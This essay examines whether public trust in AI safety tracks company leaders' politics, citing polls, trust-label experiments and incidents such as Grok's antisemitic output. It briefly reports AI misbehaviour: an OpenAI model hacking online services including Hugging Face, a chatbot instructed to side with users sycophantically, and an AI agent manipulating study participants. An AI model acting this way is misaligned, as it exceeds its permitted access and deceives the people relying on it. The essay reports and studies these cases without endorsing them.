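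Antisemitic abuse goes beyond political slant because it is a failure to control harmful output, so in this case a leader's political aims may have made a system less safe in another sense. But if hasty changes were to blame, an equally hasty owner with the opposite politics could have caused a similar failure. Google's leaders are not known for campaigning for either party, yet Brookings describes how the company's Gemini once generated historically inaccurate images of Nazis and America's Founding Fathers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias.

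The July incident is a good reason to ask how xAI tests its changes before releasing them. A company that rewrites a public chatbot's instructions overnight might be equally careless with users' data, or it might have a separate security team that Musk never interferes with. The posts can't show which is true, and they are weak evidence about Grok 4.7, which came out more than a year later.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

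OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers has no obvious connection to party politics. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

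The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

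Neither account describes anything a model did. The firings did not immediately make ChatGPT more or less likely to leak a conversation, but they could change how much outsiders should trust OpenAI's reports. If the researchers are right, employees who find a problem now have more reason to keep quiet, and a reassuring report from the company is weaker evidence of safety. If OpenAI is right, it enforced its rules on sensitive information, which is part of good security.

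Outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether the researchers were punished for raising concerns or fired for mishandling secrets. Their messages with METR and the policy they supposedly broke would help. Altman's political donations wouldn't, because a chief executive of either party could do either.

None of the audits of political slant tested whether a chatbot leaks private data, helps people make weapons or escapes human control, so they offer no evidence that a leader's politics predicts any of these. Comparing companies' safety records wouldn't show this either, because Musk is the only leader of a major AI developer who campaigns so heavily for one party. Even if his politics had no effect on security, Grok would have a one-in-six chance of ranking worst among six chatbots.

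## Whether safety records and test results change people's minds

An audit can show what a chatbot does without changing anyone's opinion of it. In the earlier equation for safety ratings, c is the number of points a clean record adds. Researchers have estimated effects similar to c by showing people certificates, warnings, test scores and news stories about AI, but most measured trust or willingness to use a system, not how dangerous people thought it was.

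People seem to start out warier of AI than of other science. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read three short items on language, medicine and dating, with half reading about AI and half about other research. In medicine, the AI group read about an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and the other group read about an experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer. The AI group trusted the advances they read about less than the other group did, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

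The dating result probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because one group read about romance with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. In medicine, men trusted the two advances about equally, while women trusted the AI one 0.35 standard deviations less. Nikolova and Angrisani also compared people by age, race, birthplace and personality, but not by party. Since everyone read about some advance, the experiment can't show whether learning about AI raised or lowered anyone's trust. It also didn't vary how safe the AI was.

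### Certification labels

A certificate gives people the result of a test they couldn't run themselves. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that described invented AI systems with or without a "trustworthy AI" label. One system, MyJob, decided which job applicants got an interview. The table shows how much the label raised average answers on seven-point scales.

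| Experiment | Trust in its competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: plain label, job applications (128 people) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2: plain label, job applications (232 people in all) | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2: label listing seven principles | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3: label listing principles, job applications (846 people in all) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
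| 3: label listing principles, music recommendations | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The third experiment is the best guide because the researchers requested a sample representative of the UK. They recruited participants for the other two through social media and direct messages, and most were young. But even the third experiment may overstate the effect of a label. The comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", a notice that real chatbots don't carry, so part of the difference could be a penalty for lacking a label.

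The label made people more likely to agree that a system was competent and also that it cared about their well-being. That looks a bit like a halo effect, although the principles behind the certificate included preventing harm.

People who had seen a labeled system also trusted an unlabeled one less than people who had seen no labels did. So if an auditor certified Claude, people might trust Gemini less even though they had learned nothing new about it. That would be reasonable if Gemini had failed the same audit, but not if no one had tested it.

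None of these systems had a named maker, so the experiments don't show whether a label works for a company whose leader people distrust. In theory, a label could work better for such a company. After a favorable report, the chance of an audit raised the distrustful Reader B's confidence from 51% to 69%, a gain of 18 points. It would raise the more trusting Reader A's confidence from 75% to 86%, a gain of 11 points.

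Some earlier research fits this. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a proposed "tipping point", below which labels raise trust in a system and above which they add nothing. It also describes the research on labels as mixed. Seals on shopping websites raised trust, but at least two studies, including one of AI certificates, found no effect.

### Warnings about a chatbot's behavior

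Unfavorable information also changes opinions, but people can think less of a chatbot and still follow it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had told the chatbot to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

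Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by nearly 0.2 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. The average person who saw a warning trusted the chatbot's morals about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of those who didn't. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

The warnings didn't detectably change how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or whether they meant to repair the relationship. But the estimates are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, about as large as the drop in trust. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't report results by party.

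DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings did make ChatGPT less persuasive. The difference most likely arose because their chatbot argued against something people believed, so a warning gave them a welcome excuse to resist. A flattering chatbot tells people what they want to hear, so heeding a warning means giving that up.

Pointing out what a chatbot is doing seems to have a much larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants interacted with a manipulative AI agent. Those who saw its tactics identified rated its intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. They also changed their beliefs less. They rated the agent 0.85 standard deviations less ethical but only 0.52 less capable, which makes sense because manipulating people takes some ability.

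The two experiments used different chatbots, and manipulation may bother people more than flattery. But users warned that a chatbot "may" mislead them still have to decide whether it is doing so now, and most will probably assume it isn't.

Evidence about individual answers may not change opinions of the whole system. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings shown to people while they used chatbots. The warnings made people think the chatbot's responses were less correct, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't show a corresponding change. So someone could learn to check Grok's medical answers and still give a pollster the same opinion of Grok.

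### Test scores with money at stake

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) measured people's choices instead of their opinions. They gave 330 people 30 small tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and paid them for correct answers. For each task, people could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw each system's score on an accuracy test. All of the good systems passed this test, as did a third of the bad ones.

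Passing the test is stronger evidence that a system is good when fewer systems are bad. If three of the ten are bad, one of them passes along with the seven good ones, so a system that passes has an 88% chance of being good. That chance falls to 67% if six are bad and to 25% if nine are bad. The same test result should therefore reassure people less when they think most companies are careless.

The scores helped people avoid bad systems and earn more, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But people didn't hand over more tasks overall. Participants in another group could see exactly which systems were good, but still gave those systems only about 58% of their tasks. They earned roughly 20% less than they would have by always using a good system.

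The test results affected which AI system people chose more than whether they used AI at all. The effect on their choice of system matters more for a company like xAI, since its users can easily switch to a rival. But the participants learned after every task whether the answer was right, and chatbot users rarely get such quick feedback about safety. The systems in the study also had no famous owners.

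### Bad answers and bad news

A bad experience with a chatbot affects some people far more than others. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust had not changed after a chatbot made something up, 20% said it was slightly lower and 31% said it was much lower. These self-reports may be mistaken. Someone who already knew that chatbots invent things also had no reason to lose trust after seeing one do it.

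One system's failures can affect people's opinions of other systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier finding of a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. This reaction would be reasonable if the systems shared a weakness, as chatbots trained on similar text may well do.

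Most people hear about serious failures from the news, and the way a story presents AI can affect how much readers trust it. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 Germans an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed the benefits and another the risks. When the article described the chatbot plainly, the positive version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The difference almost disappeared when the article also called the chatbot precise and objective, or warm and empathetic.

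In a second experiment, 868 people read a positive or negative article about AI and then used a chatbot. The article had no detectable direct effect on their trust in the chatbot, perhaps because their own experience with it outweighed what they had read. But the article was about labor shortages and the chatbot explained brain–computer interfaces, so the article had little bearing on whether to trust the chatbot.

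### OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack

In summer 2026, the public learned that an OpenAI model had hacked several online services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Soon afterward, TechSpot reported that OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its new Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities.

Altman was still the second most trusted of nine executives in CNBC's August poll of young adults, with 31%. That result doesn't show whether the incident harmed him, because he might have had 40% in June. The Harris ranking from February and March can't serve as a baseline because it measured the company's reputation among the general public, not young adults' views of its leader.

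Broader surveys don't show whether safety records and test results change people's minds either. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025, and that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined. A yearly survey can't link such a change to one event. But in Navigator's monthly figures, opinions of AI improved in early autumn.

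A daily survey could better show whether trust in OpenAI fell in the week of the news. Morning Consult runs one that measures how much people trust various AI brands to do the right thing. But with 1,000 people in each period, a fall of less than about four points could easily be chance.

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would help rule out a general change in mood, but it could also hide some of the damage. If trust in OpenAI fell by eight points and the "one bad apple" effect lowered trust in its rivals by three, the comparison would show a loss of only five. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra also makes changes in trust harder to interpret, since people may have trusted the company more for being cautious or less for having built something so dangerous.

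The Hugging Face incident may at least persuade people on both sides. *AI message testing August 2026*, by the research firm Engagious (2026), recommends a story about AI risk that "works with men and women of both ideologies". The story begins with current problems such as job losses, then covers the Hugging Face incident and possible catastrophes, and ends with proposed regulations. The finding is about the whole story, so people might have responded just as well without the incident. It also concerns support for rules on AI, not whether ChatGPT is safe to use.

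### Counting crashes

Driverless cars are a better case for comparing opinion with evidence because injuries are easier to count than harmful conversations. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

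Chance is unlikely to explain much of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance, Waymo had 180. Random variation in a count of 180 is about 26 either way, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The choice of comparison matters more, and Waymo made that choice. If the right comparison were a careful driver with half as many crashes, the reduction would be 64%, which would still be impressive.

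A good crash rate also leaves out driving errors that don't cause a crash. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so the episode wouldn't add to its count of injury crashes. People could reasonably treat it as a warning of worse to come, but they could also remember it vividly without ever hearing about the crash rate.

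Tesla's crash statistics are hard to compare with Waymo's because they mostly cover cars with a human driver who is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. A low crash rate could be due to the software, the driver or the kind of road. Someone who says Waymo is safer than Tesla may be right, but can't show it by comparing the companies' published numbers.

Tesla and Waymo would still make a good test of leader reputation. Musk is one of the best-known political figures in the country, unlike Waymo's leaders. If Democrats thought Tesla's robotaxis were much less safe than Republicans did, but the parties agreed about Waymo's, opinions of Musk would be the most likely reason. Researchers could then show both groups crash rates that an outside body had measured in the same way for each company, and see how much of the gap remained. They would have to ask about safety directly,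 not about willingness to buy a Tesla.

### Expert grades and public trust

Outside experts grade the companies that make chatbots, although chatbots have no crash rate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, publishes one such assessment, the AI Safety Index. The table compares how five American companies ranked in the index's December 2025 edition with how much young adults trusted the companies' leaders in CNBC's August 2026 poll.

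| Company | Order in the safety index | Trust in its leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 24% (Amodei) |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 31% (Altman) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 26% (Sundar Pichai of Google) |
| xAI | 4th | 30% (Musk) |
| Meta | 5th | 29% (Zuckerberg) |

The company with the best safety grade has the least trusted leader of the five, but five companies are too few to show that the public ignores safety. The rankings by safety grade and by trust in the leader agree on the order of four of the ten pairs of companies. Shuffling the names at random would produce agreement on four pairs or fewer about 41% of the time. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are also effectively tied.

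With only five companies, the two rankings would have to agree almost perfectly for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those rankings match the index on at least nine of the ten pairs. The Harris ranking puts Anthropic well above OpenAI, as the index does, but two rankings will put any given pair in the same order half the time by chance.

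Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that people had learned from safety evidence. Amodei talks about safety constantly, which could improve his company's reputation whether or not anyone reads its test results. His talk could also be a sign that he spends more on what the experts grade. The index is only partly evidence of behavior, because many of its grades concern companies' policies and disclosures.

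### AI models as judges

Reputation can also affect the evidence when AI models do the grading, as they did in the Swedish audit and Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the writing in four documents, changing only the filename to suggest a different author. This typically shifted scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but the largest difference between filenames within one document was 0.85. The judges didn't consistently favor their own company's name. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found much larger effects with older models and blog posts. False names moved the share of votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. The name "Claude"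 tended to help a post and "Gemini" to hurt it. Both studies measured judgments of writing, so the effect on safety grades could be larger or smaller. Researchers can easily avoid most of the problem by removing the names first, though a judge may still recognize a model by its style.

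## What this means for public argument about AI safety

In public argument, unlike in a blind test, everybody knows who is speaking, and people who dislike a safety claim often respond by talking about the speaker.

### Donors and salesmen

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, George Landrith of the Frontiers of Freedom Institute argued in the Washington Examiner that the company's limits on military use of Claude were mostly public relations. His article, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, introduced Amodei as a "Kamala Harris donor." Landrith had led a letter urging Hegseth to cancel the company's contract.

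He also made an argument unrelated to Amodei's donations. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, so Anthropic formally had the protection it was asking for. Someone could answer that a contract still helps if the law changes or officials interpret it loosely. Readers can weigh both points without knowing which candidate Amodei supported.

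Amodei usually answers charges of partisanship by saying he wants "policy over politics". He also had support from people at rival companies. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) describes a court brief in which almost 40 Google and OpenAI employees agreed with Anthropic about the risks of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Commercial interest doesn't explain the OpenAI employees' signatures, since they were helping a direct competitor, but shared politics might.

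Landrith did ask one very good question: would the people applauding Anthropic also applaud Musk if he set limits on Starlink or SpaceX according to his own politics? Anyone who would applaud only one of them should be able to point to a difference between the two cases besides who is involved.

Critics also say that warnings about AI are marketing. There is some truth to this, since Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argued that this emphasis backfires with the general public because constant talk of safety makes people think of danger. By the 1930s, airlines were keeping mountains and night flights out of their advertisements for this reason. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television ad showing a burning house and rows of tombstones,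 which Altman said he had thought was satire.

Amodei instead blames the public's distrust on the industry's failure, so far, to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases. Neither he nor Gioino has tested their explanation. The airline comparison also has a weakness, because airlines could stop advertising safety while government investigators kept publishing the causes of crashes. If AI companies stopped discussing risks, the public would lose much more information.

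Many Americans are also suspicious when companies propose rules for their own industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought the companies did so mainly to help themselves, 15% thought self-interest and the public interest counted equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say.

Anthropic can reply that it would have to follow the rules it has proposed, which include mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones (Anthropic, 2026). But a rule that applies to everyone can still favor the biggest companies. If testing costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Exempting small companies removes most of this advantage, so critics would learn more from checking which companies a rule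 covers than from asking who proposed it.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders made these charges against each other. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta had rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

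Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it should often be allowed to do whole tasks, such as driving a car. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reported that he accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

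Everyone involved had a commercial interest, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before. But the best evidence is what Amodei has said and what the companies have built. Most of his remarks fit his denial, since a person can want AI to make medical decisions and still oppose government by AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The remark that is hardest to reconcile with his denial is in a 2024 essay, where he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. That sounds a lot like governing, although he added that the systems could take their standards from human values.

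His charge against his rivals can also be tested. If ChatGPT keeps people in control more than Claude does, it should act without permission less often or be easier to stop. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) thought the leaders' positions were closer than their rhetoric suggested.

### What a conflict of interest can show

A conflict of interest is a good reason to give a claim less weight, but rarely a reason to think it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could help hackers attack a power grid, and the company that made it then warns that it could. The reader thinks the company would issue this warning 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Their confidence should then rise to 63%.

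A cynical reader might think the company would issue the warning 80% of the time whether or not it was true, because frightening models attract investors. That reader should ignore the warning and keep their estimate at 30%. To drop to 5%, they would have to believe that the company is about eight times as likely to give the warning when it is false as when it is true, which would mean that it tends to hide real dangers and invent false ones.

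This discount applies only to claims that people accept on somebody's word, such as a company's account of its unreleased model. It doesn't apply to Landrith's point about surveillance law, because anyone can look up the law.

People may not make these distinctions. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) had 439 college students and 199 other adults read scientific claims, each with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist seemed to damage a claim as much as attacks on its evidence did. That looks like an overreaction, because a scientist with a conflict of interest can still have good data, though proof of past fraud should do more damage than a quibble about sample size. The experiments measured attitudes to scientific claims, and nobody knows whether attacks on AI executives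 work equally well.

### Climate change as a precedent

If critics keep tying AI safety to Democratic donors, and Democrats keep taking it up, it could become a Democratic cause. Republicans have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s, and *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argued that statements by leading Democrats helped to bring this about. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. Something else could have driven both the coverage and the polls, so they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, which provided more evidence that the cues affected skepticism.

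If they are right, Republicans could turn against AI safety just because prominent Democrats adopted it loudly enough, even if Republican leaders never attacked it. Sanders's name had a similar effect on support for the AI stock plan, putting off Republicans without attracting many other people.

Opinion doesn't always follow politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives doubted global warming largely because of what political elites said, but that following the news had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Presumably many of them rejected evolution for religious reasons that didn't depend on politicians. Most people have no comparable basis for judging whether a chatbot could help somebody make a weapon, so in this respect AI safety is probably more like climate change.

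One advantage for AI safety is that neither party owns the issue yet. The Atlantic Council describes opposition to data centers from both environmentalists and deeply Republican communities, and notes that 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop a plan to bar states from regulating AI. Wes Moore, a possible Democratic presidential candidate, recently cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) concluded that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

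### How deep the agreement goes

Democrats and Republicans agree about most AI safety rules, but they agree less when a question mentions the rules' drawbacks or asks about the government's record. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which Vigers and Lall asked whether the government should keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The table compares their results with those of other surveys. All of these surveys measure support for policies, not how safe people think any system is.

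| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must disclose safety test results (Verasight) | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Government can block a risky system (Verasight) | 83% | 80% | 3 points |
| Independent experts must review the most powerful systems (Verasight) | 91% | 87% | 4 points |
| Keep safety rules even if development slows (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
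| Government should be involved in developing and regulating AI (Anthropic) | 79% | 68% | 11 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

If Verasight interviewed about 550 people from each party, the margin of error on the gaps between them is about four points, so the parties may not differ at all on its three questions. Those questions didn't mention any downside, though, and the nine-point gap appeared when Vigers and Lall mentioned one. The largest gap came from a question that partly measured opinion of Trump's government, which Democrats had other reasons to criticize. The surveys used different samples at different times, so this pattern is only suggestive.

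Anthropic's conflict of interest is a reason to discount its figures, since the company wants regulation and designed the survey. But YouGov conducted the interviews, and Anthropic also published the unflattering finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI.

Some of the support is also fairly weak. Verasight found that 55% of adults strongly supported disclosure, but only 47% of those under 30 did. People who support it less strongly might change their minds more easily if their party's leaders opposed it.

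### Independent testers

Independent testing has the most evidence from studies of AI of any of the possible remedies. Vigers and Lall found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to run them, and 37% wanted the companies to (people could choose more than one). Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in their seven-country experiment also tended to prefer public oversight to self-regulation.

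People can want AI systems tested without believing the results. In Anthropic's survey, only 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, though far fewer trusted the companies. The closest evidence on belief comes from the experiments in which certificates raised trust in invented AI systems, but none of those systems had a leader whom people might dislike.

People also have to see the tester as neutral. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) cites a 2009 survey about two supposedly nonpartisan groups in the debate over Obama's health care plan. In that survey, 68% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had confidence in the American Medical Association. For AARP, which represents older Americans, the figures were 69% and 43%. An AI testing laboratory could face a similar partisan gap in confidence if it took most of its money from one party's donors.

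### Speakers who have a reason to say the opposite

Berinsky's own experiments tested a different remedy, a correction from someone with a political reason to stay quiet. In May 2010 he studied the false rumor that Obama's health care law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. Some people read only the rumor, while others also read a correction from nonpartisan organizations. Two other groups read the rumor, this correction and a denial, which came from a Republican senator in one group and a Democratic congressman in the other. Both politicians had helped draft the relevant provisions. The table shows how many people rejected the rumor, among about 700 attentive participants he interviewed twice.

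| What people read | Rejected the rumor immediately | Rejected it about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 57% |
| The rumor | 43% | 43% |
| The rumor and a nonpartisan correction | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 68% | 58% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 61% | 53% |

The Republican's denial worked best among both Democrats and Republicans, but its lead over the Democrat's denial could have been due to chance. A week later, the people who had read it held about the same views as they would have if they had read nothing.

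The speaker had a clearer effect on support for the law itself, at least among attentive participants. Of those who read the Republican's denial, 48% supported the law, compared with 37% of those who read the Democrat's. So a speaker from the expected side may do some harm. Repeating a rumor also seemed to strengthen it. In a second experiment, people who had to answer questions that quoted the rumor were less likely to reject it afterwards. Someone defending AI safety research should therefore probably avoid opening with the accusation that it is a Democratic scheme.

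Research on climate change suggests the same. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested corrections from different partisan sources. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports that Republicans speaking against their party's interest were more persuasive than scientists. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change and found it could be more effective when it came from military or Republican leaders.

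None of this evidence is about AI, where people may disagree about what a speaker's interests are. A chief executive who warns that his own product is dangerous seems to be speaking against his interest, but someone who thinks the warning is marketing will think he is serving it. The OpenAI employees who defended Anthropic are a much clearer case of speaking against interest, as is a Republican senator who calls for tougher disclosure rules while a Republican president resists them.

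A joint statement by a Republican and a Democrat would give each side a speaker it likes. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, a joint statement should help, but nobody seems to have tested one on AI. The choice of speakers may also matter less than what they say, since partisans in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment responded to good arguments even when their own leader disagreed.

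### Putting results before names

Safety reports could also present the test results before naming the company, so that readers read the evidence before they know whose it is. This would be easy, but it probably wouldn't do much, since party endorsements in Little and Nunnari's experiment had no more effect when they came first than when they came later. Nobody has tested whether the order matters in AI safety reports.

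A more promising approach is to hide names from the graders, as researchers have already done in studies of political slant. A testing laboratory could grade the models blind and then publish the results with names, because people choosing a chatbot need to know which one failed.

### Why leaders belong in the debate

Public debate about AI safety should still consider company leaders, because a chief executive helps decide what the company builds next and safety tests measure only existing models. Amodei's views on which decisions AI should take over are relevant because he may be able to act on them, and tests of today's Claude cannot show what he would do with a much more capable model.

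People can also object to a leader's power without thinking that his chatbot is dangerous. When Navigator Research gave Americans a list of industries in April 2026, 34% said tech and AI companies had too much influence over US politics. In competitive congressional districts, 65% agreed that AI chief executives were "part of a corrupt elite". That wording is loaded, so the result is a poor guide to opinions of any particular leader. But it is reasonable to worry about the influence of someone who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on elections.

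Discussing chief executives' conduct can help make the case for regulating their companies, even if, as Aronoff objected, discussing their characters distracts from it. For example, how quickly Musk changed Grok in July 2025 may be the best argument for requiring companies to test changes to a public chatbot before release.
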